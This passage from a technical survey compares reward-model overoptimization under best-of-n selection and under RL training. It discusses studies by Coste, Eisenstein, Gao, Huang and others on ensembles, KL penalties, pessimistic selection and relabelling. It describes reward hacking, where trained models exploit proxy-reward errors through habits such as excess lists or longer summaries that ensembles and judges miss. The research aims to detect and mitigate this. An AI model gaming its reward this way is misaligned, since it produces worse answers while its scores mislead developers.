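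Another version puts a learned verifier inside the training loop. The verifier chooses one of 32 answers, and the model earns a reward only if the chosen answer is correct. The model can therefore learn to avoid wrong answers that the verifier tends to choose. Training this way raised best-of-32 accuracy with the learned verifier from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. It did not significantly raise pass@32. The models trained with an exact checker did worse when the learned verifier chose the answer, though still better than the untrained model.

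More variety and better resistance to the verifier's errors are therefore separate improvements, and they can conflict. When Chow and colleagues made the untrained model's sampling more random, best-of-n accuracy fell faster as n grew, apparently because the model produced more strange answers for the verifier to misjudge.

This matters for training methods that reward only the best samples. Under the objective in *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), only the model's highest-scoring outputs contribute. The paper argues that this justifies models that are less coherent on average but whose best outputs are better. That seems reasonable when a correct checker scores the outputs. But a learned reward model's errors are concentrated among its highest scores, so the same objective could reinforce those errors.

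### Reusing the reward model

Best-of-n protects less against overoptimization when it is applied after RL. It still makes an answer at most n times as likely, but relative to the trained model, which may already produce exploits often. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of the trained model's answers and always gets the highest score from the reward model used in training. Best-of-16 with that reward model returns the exploit 15% of the time. Best-of-16 with a new reward model that scored the exploit poorly would almost never return it.

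There is some evidence that using the same reward model for both RL and best-of-n limits the gains. In the web-browsing experiment of Nakano and colleagues, combining the two was hardly better than best-of-n alone. They suggest that both methods were exploiting the same reward model. They also note that RL makes the model's samples less varied, which could produce the same result without any exploitation. Chow and colleagues found that ordinary RL against their learned verifier, followed by best-of-n with the same verifier, did poorly. They suspect reward hacking but did not test for it.

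*Math-Shepherd* (2023) comes closest to comparing selection by the reward model used in training with selection by a different one. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on mathematics using PPO with a process reward model, then drew 256 solutions to each test problem. They selected a solution with either the same kind of process reward model, apparently the same one, or an outcome reward model that this PPO run had not used. They also took a majority vote among the final answers, which needs no reward model.

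| Selection method | MATH, before PPO | MATH, after PPO | GSM8K, before PPO | GSM8K, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1% | 42.3% | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| Process reward model | 37.3% | 41.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 36.4% | 41.3% | 86.2% | 87.6% |

PPO improved the results of every selection method, but it improved majority voting more than selection by either reward model. On MATH, the process reward model went from 2.2 points ahead of the vote to 1.2 behind, and the outcome reward model went from 1.3 ahead to 1.0 behind. If reuse were the main problem, the outcome reward model should have fallen much less relative to the vote. The team's explanation is that the original reward model was too weak to judge the improved model.

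However, the outcome reward model isn't fully independent of the process reward model. Both have the same base model and were trained on the same solutions, so they may share many errors. The MATH test also has only 500 problems, so one percentage point is five problems.

DAV's results suggest the opposite. Searching after training with the same aesthetic score used in training raised that score by more than a point, with no clear fall in ImageReward or variety. However, ImageReward can miss visible damage, and DAV did not test the search with a different reward.

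Applying best-of-n to an RL-trained model plausibly works better with a new reward model than with the one used in training, but no controlled experiment appears to have measured the benefit. Such an experiment would apply best-of-n to the same RL-trained model twice, once with the reward model from training and once with an equally accurate one trained on separate data, and judge both sets of answers by a third measure.

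### Adding guidance to a fine-tuned image model

Guidance doesn't use the reward, but it can still interfere with fine-tuning. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studies DiffusionNFT, a method that fine-tunes an image model by contrasting its higher-scoring pictures with its lower-scoring ones. The paper applies it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear as described, OCR checks whether requested words are legible, and the third combines PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore.

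Before fine-tuning, a guidance scale of 4 raised the GenEval score from 0.28 to 0.64 and the OCR score from 0.11 to 0.53. After fine-tuning, the same guidance lowered the optimized reward in all three cases:

| Reward optimized | Fine-tuned, no guidance | Fine-tuned, guidance added | GuidanceNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.914 |
| OCR | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.975 |
| Combined preference scores | 1.519 | 1.495 | 1.528 |

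The proxy reward itself fell, so this drop isn't overoptimization. It may happen partly because guidance amplifies what training changed. If training changes only the prediction with the prompt, a guidance scale of 4 makes that change four times as large. Damage to the prediction without the prompt doesn't explain everything. In an ImageNet experiment, restoring the original version of that prediction left most of the decline in place.

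The model trained for legible text was also overoptimized before guidance was added. It drew the words but largely lost the surrounding scene, and its GenEval score was 0.035. Adding guidance raised that score to 0.265, which reversed some of the harm from training, but it also reversed most of the gain in legibility.

Using guidance throughout training to solve this problem could make standard DiffusionNFT collapse. At each noisy picture, the method predicts a velocity, the direction towards a finished picture. It fits one prediction to high-scoring pictures and a mirror-image prediction to low-scoring ones. The two predictions share a centre, which must equal the average velocity found by adding fresh noise to the model's own finished pictures. A guided model's prediction generally doesn't equal that average, because guidance doesn't follow the path defined by the added noise.

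Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the velocities for high-scoring and low-scoring pictures, $e$ the error in the centre, and $\alpha$ the average reward, between 0 and 1, at that noisy picture. The resulting update is proportional to

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta + (1-2\alpha)\,e.$$

The error has no effect when $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\alpha = 0.2$, the update is $0.32\,\Delta + 0.6\,e$, so an error just over half the size of $\Delta$ and in the opposite direction is enough to reverse the update and move the model away from the reward.

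Liu and colleagues correct this with an extra network, used only during training, that learns the right centre from the guided pictures. Their measurements support the explanation, since runs with larger errors in the centre collapsed faster and the corrected run kept improving. However, the mechanism is specific to DiffusionNFT, and it explains the collapse during guided training better than the drop when guidance is added after training.

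The correction also improved quality that the reward didn't measure. For the model trained on legible text, it raised the GenEval score from 0.035 to 0.488. But the original model with guidance scored 0.636 and also had a higher ImageReward (0.82 compared with 0.43), so training for legible text still reduced general quality somewhat, even with the correction.

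## Which countermeasures work for selection, and which for training?

Some countermeasures make sense in only one setting. Clip and Delta fix how training adds up step scores, while local noise search and DAS change how a frozen image model generates pictures. Combining several reward models, optimizing less, and lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers could each work in both settings. Of these, combining reward models has the most evidence in both.

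### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose all five models give a sound answer 1 point, while four of them give a bad answer 0 and the fifth gives it 10. Ranking by mean score favors the bad answer, 2 to 1, but ranking by lowest score favors the sound one, 1 to 0. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favors the sound answer, because the bad answer's variance of 16 lowers its score to −6. But if all five models gave the bad answer 10 points, it would win under all three rules.

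In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates, but averaging the scores led to it when labels were noisy. The reward gains are measured at the largest n, so a developer who had already chosen a good n for the single proxy would presumably gain less.

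Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. When labels were noisy, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold in training against the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. PPO trained against the mean apparently drifted towards answers that only some of the proxies overrated.

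The gold reward in this experiment was itself a learned model, so any error it shared with all five proxies would have gone unnoticed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared errors using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

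Disagreement among separately pretrained reward models made ensembles of them more useful than ensembles that shared their pretraining. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, the win rate against the starting model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

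Under PPO, this judge's scores fell most often in runs with a single reward model. With separately pretrained ensembles, they fell only when the members were the smallest size. Evaluation with a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimization, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured specific habits in the trained models' answers. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the dialogue data, but roughly 50% after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them. Members tend to disagree about close calls, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the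 same wrong direction. The reward models that Choudhury fitted to separate data had also failed to disagree.

Selection can also amplify a shared preference if the preferred feature is common. If a model writes lists 8% of the time, best-of-16 has at least one list to choose from 74% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists only after RL, so they don't show how much selection increases their frequency in practice.

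The two studies disagree about the best way to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or nearly so, but they drew at most 64 candidates, and more conservative methods may help only under stronger optimization. They also note that the lowest score could always come from the same reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows any constant to be added to all of a model's scores for a prompt. They prevented this by penalizing scores far from zero when fitting the models.

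*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains when averaging reward models works for exponential tilting. If the reward model overrates an answer by $\delta$ points, tilting multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point error multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If only one of five reward models makes the error, averaging shrinks it to 0.2 points and the factor to 7.4. If all five make it, the factor stays at 22,000. The paper proves that as an ensemble grows, the gold reward approaches what tilting by the models' average score would give, including the effect of any biases in that average.

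Best-of-n responds differently from training because it selects the highest-scoring candidate, whatever the margin. Reducing an error in that candidate's score from one point to 0.2 helps only if another candidate then scores highest.

### Stopping early

For best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n. HedgeTune, the procedure of Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n from a set of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. It replaces the proxy scores with quantiles and records the gold reward $r(u)$ at each quantile $u$. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is the average of $r(u)$ under the density $nu^{n-1}$, and it peaks where its derivative is zero:

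$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

HedgeTune solves this numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For example, suppose $r(u) = u - u^{100}$, so that quality rises with the proxy score until close to the top and then drops to zero. The expected gold reward is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+100},$$

which peaks at n = 10 with a value of 0.82. At n = 100 it is back to 0.49, exactly where it was at n = 1.

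The gold scores are needed only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. Their test used proxies like those of Coste and colleagues on 800 prompts with 12,600 scored answers each, or about 10 million gold scores, far more than people could provide. Labelling random answers is also inefficient, because half the winners in best-of-100 come from the top 0.7% of answers and most of the labels would provide little information about them.

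On these proxies, HedgeTune found the peak when there was one, though tuning can't raise the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best setting returned the reference model's ordinary answers. The 10% gain described earlier came from the artificial test and was measured against best-of-n with too many candidates. The best n can also differ from prompt to prompt, so using a single value is a compromise.

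Testing many values of n takes little work because they can share one pool of answers. In a training run, by contrast, each checkpoint produces different answers, which need their own gold scores.

Labelled answers from the reference model can still say something about training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that exact tilting changes the average gold reward by

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r,\ \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right).$$

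Developers could therefore estimate the effect of a KL penalty, or compare two reward models, before training a policy. In the team's tests, which used one reward for both roles, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, though weak penalties needed more. The estimate misses errors too rare to appear among those answers, which PPO may well find.

The usual countermeasure in training is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength in PPO with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

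In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. The paper leaves the reason unexplained and notes that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Later results partly support the view that a penalty acts like stopping a run early. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a single proxy needed a strong penalty, which lowered gold reward, as stopping a run too soon would. But in Singhal and colleagues' target-length experiment, the win rate was lower without a penalty, which suggests that a penalty can sometimes do more than stop a run.

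Eisenstein and colleagues object to reading the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from a single run, because a partly trained model may not be the best one available at its divergence. They trained a separate model for each penalty strength, roughly to convergence. Overoptimization still appeared, and ensembles of reward models improved the trade-off. A KL penalty therefore seems worth combining with a better reward model, but it can't replace one. Kwa and colleagues proved that no penalty strength is reliably safe when the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

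### Pessimism about high scores

Huang and colleagues separate the number of candidates from the strength of optimization. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each answer by

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution and $\tau$ is a cutoff. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in exponential tilting it grows exponentially. This is the exact solution when the penalty on the proxy reward is the chi-squared divergence, which rises sharply if a rare output becomes common. The algorithm works as follows:

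1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the weights average 1.
3. Calculate $M$, the weight of an answer with the highest possible score.
4. Go through a set of N answers one at a time, accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more random answer.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\gamma = 0.2$. The cutoff is then 1/3 and $M$ is 3.3. The algorithm never accepts the answer that scores 0.2, and accepts the others with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70%, respectively, when it reaches them. Best-of-4 would always return the answer that scores 0.8.

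Pessimistic selection makes no answer more than about $M$ times as likely as under the reference model, however large N is. If an exploit with a perfect score appears once in a million answers, best-of-1,000,000 returns it 63% of the time. With the settings in this example, pessimistic selection would return it in about three of every million runs.

Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \gamma\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma},$$

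with $C$ for coverage and $\varepsilon$ for the reward model's error, as before. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best $\gamma$ gives a total of 0.09, compared with 0.19 for best-of-n at its best n. The bound holds for every N above a minimum, so extra samples can't weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues add in a footnote that actual performance can still fall with N if it started out better than the bound. Choosing the best $\gamma$ also requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, so in practice this method needs tuning too.

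They compared it with best-of-8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the change in accuracy from the reference model:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
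| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism helps most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n noticeably hurt performance. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the team tuned $\gamma$ but left n at its maximum.

*From Curiosity to Caution* calls this approach too conservative, since it holds back every unusual answer, including the good ones. Its own method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. A small network $P$ learns to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ on ordinary answers from the language model. On unusual answers its predictions tend to be worse, and the error lowers the score:

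$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

Best-of-n then proceeds as usual with the corrected scores. The extra computation is of the same order as scoring the answer once more.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same OASST reward model. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks from other fields.

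| Score used for selection | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. Those results are better evidence of how poor the reward model was on those benchmarks than of how to use it.

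Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In the paper's main example, the reward model favored a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, while caution favored a short, correct one that followed it. If grading depends on that format, choosing familiar-looking answers would raise accuracy even without better reasoning.

The choice of features strongly affected accuracy. When the small network predicted the features of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than the small one, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

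Neither paper tests its method as a training reward. Pessimistic selection closely resembles χPO, an earlier training method that learns from a fixed set of preferences under a chi-squared penalty and has a similar guarantee. For RL, *From Curiosity to Caution* only suggests doing the opposite of its method, rewarding unfamiliar answers to encourage exploration.

Caution would be harder to use in training. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the model whose answers the small network was trained on, but during training the model's answers move steadily away from those. If the small network stays fixed, it will penalize real improvements along with exploits, and PPO may find exploits that the network happens to predict well. If developers keep updating the network on the model's new answers, it will learn to predict an exploit as the exploit spreads, and the penalty will shrink. The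 variance rule of Coste and colleagues is the only score correction described here that researchers have tested in both settings, and PPO still needed a KL penalty alongside it.

### New labels during training

Developers can also retrain the reward model on human comparisons of the current model's answers. This can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares. For example, if half the model's answers have become unnecessary lists, annotators will see many of them and can rate them lower, unless they favor such lists too.

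Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL law. Suppose developers divide a run that covers a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) into $k$ equal parts and retrain the reward model before each one. If every part follows the same law and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

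where $\beta$ is the law's loss constant, not the KL penalty. Retraining adds $\beta d\log k$, so it matters more the further the model moves.

Taken literally, the formula makes the peak $k$ times as high, which can't continue for long. An already improved model would need to have as much to gain in each round as the original did, but the team's own larger, better policy gained less from optimization. They expect the formula to fail once the parts become too short, but ran no experiment to test it. Coste and colleagues likewise leave open whether ensembles still help when developers keep retraining the reward model.

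New labels matter more in training than in selection because training keeps changing the language model's answers, which can end up far from any that annotators have judged, as in the summarization experiment of Stiennon and colleagues. In selection, the language model is fixed and retraining the reward model changes only which of its candidates is chosen, so a label stays relevant for as long as that language model is in use.

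The labelled answers have to include winners of the selection. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 random answers will probably include none. Among 1,000 winners of best-of-100, about ten will contain the exploit if it always scores highest. One or two rounds of labelling winners could remove the most common exploits from selection. In training, each correction changes the answers the model produces, so the labelling has to continue.

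### Costs, detection and repair

Safeguards for selection require extra computation every time the model answers a prompt. Best-of-16 with five reward models needs 16 answers and 80 scores per prompt. A model trained against the ensemble no longer needs it once training is over. Training five reward models from one pretrained model takes relatively little computation. Pretraining five separate ones takes much more, but gave better results.

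Very large searches take a lot of compute even without safeguards. With a language model of only 1.4 billion parameters, Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 GPU-minutes per prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n gave nearly the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO gave much less. But this took up to almost 10,000 candidates per prompt. They also measured the same reward that was being optimized, so the result doesn't show that best-of-n gives better answers.

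Damage from training is often easier to notice because the same habit appears across the model's answers. Simple statistics, such as average length or the share of answers that are lists, can reveal habits that an ensemble misses. An automatic judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model may miss them too, as happened to Eisenstein and colleagues. Best-of-n can return a bad answer on a few prompts while the average still looks good, but the rejected candidates remain available, so a developer can check whether people prefer the selected answer to a random one from the same pool.

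Selection is also easier to repair because it leaves the language model unchanged, so a corrected reward model takes effect with the next answer. After training, correcting the reward model doesn't change the language model, and returning to an earlier checkpoint also discards whatever the language model learned correctly after that point.
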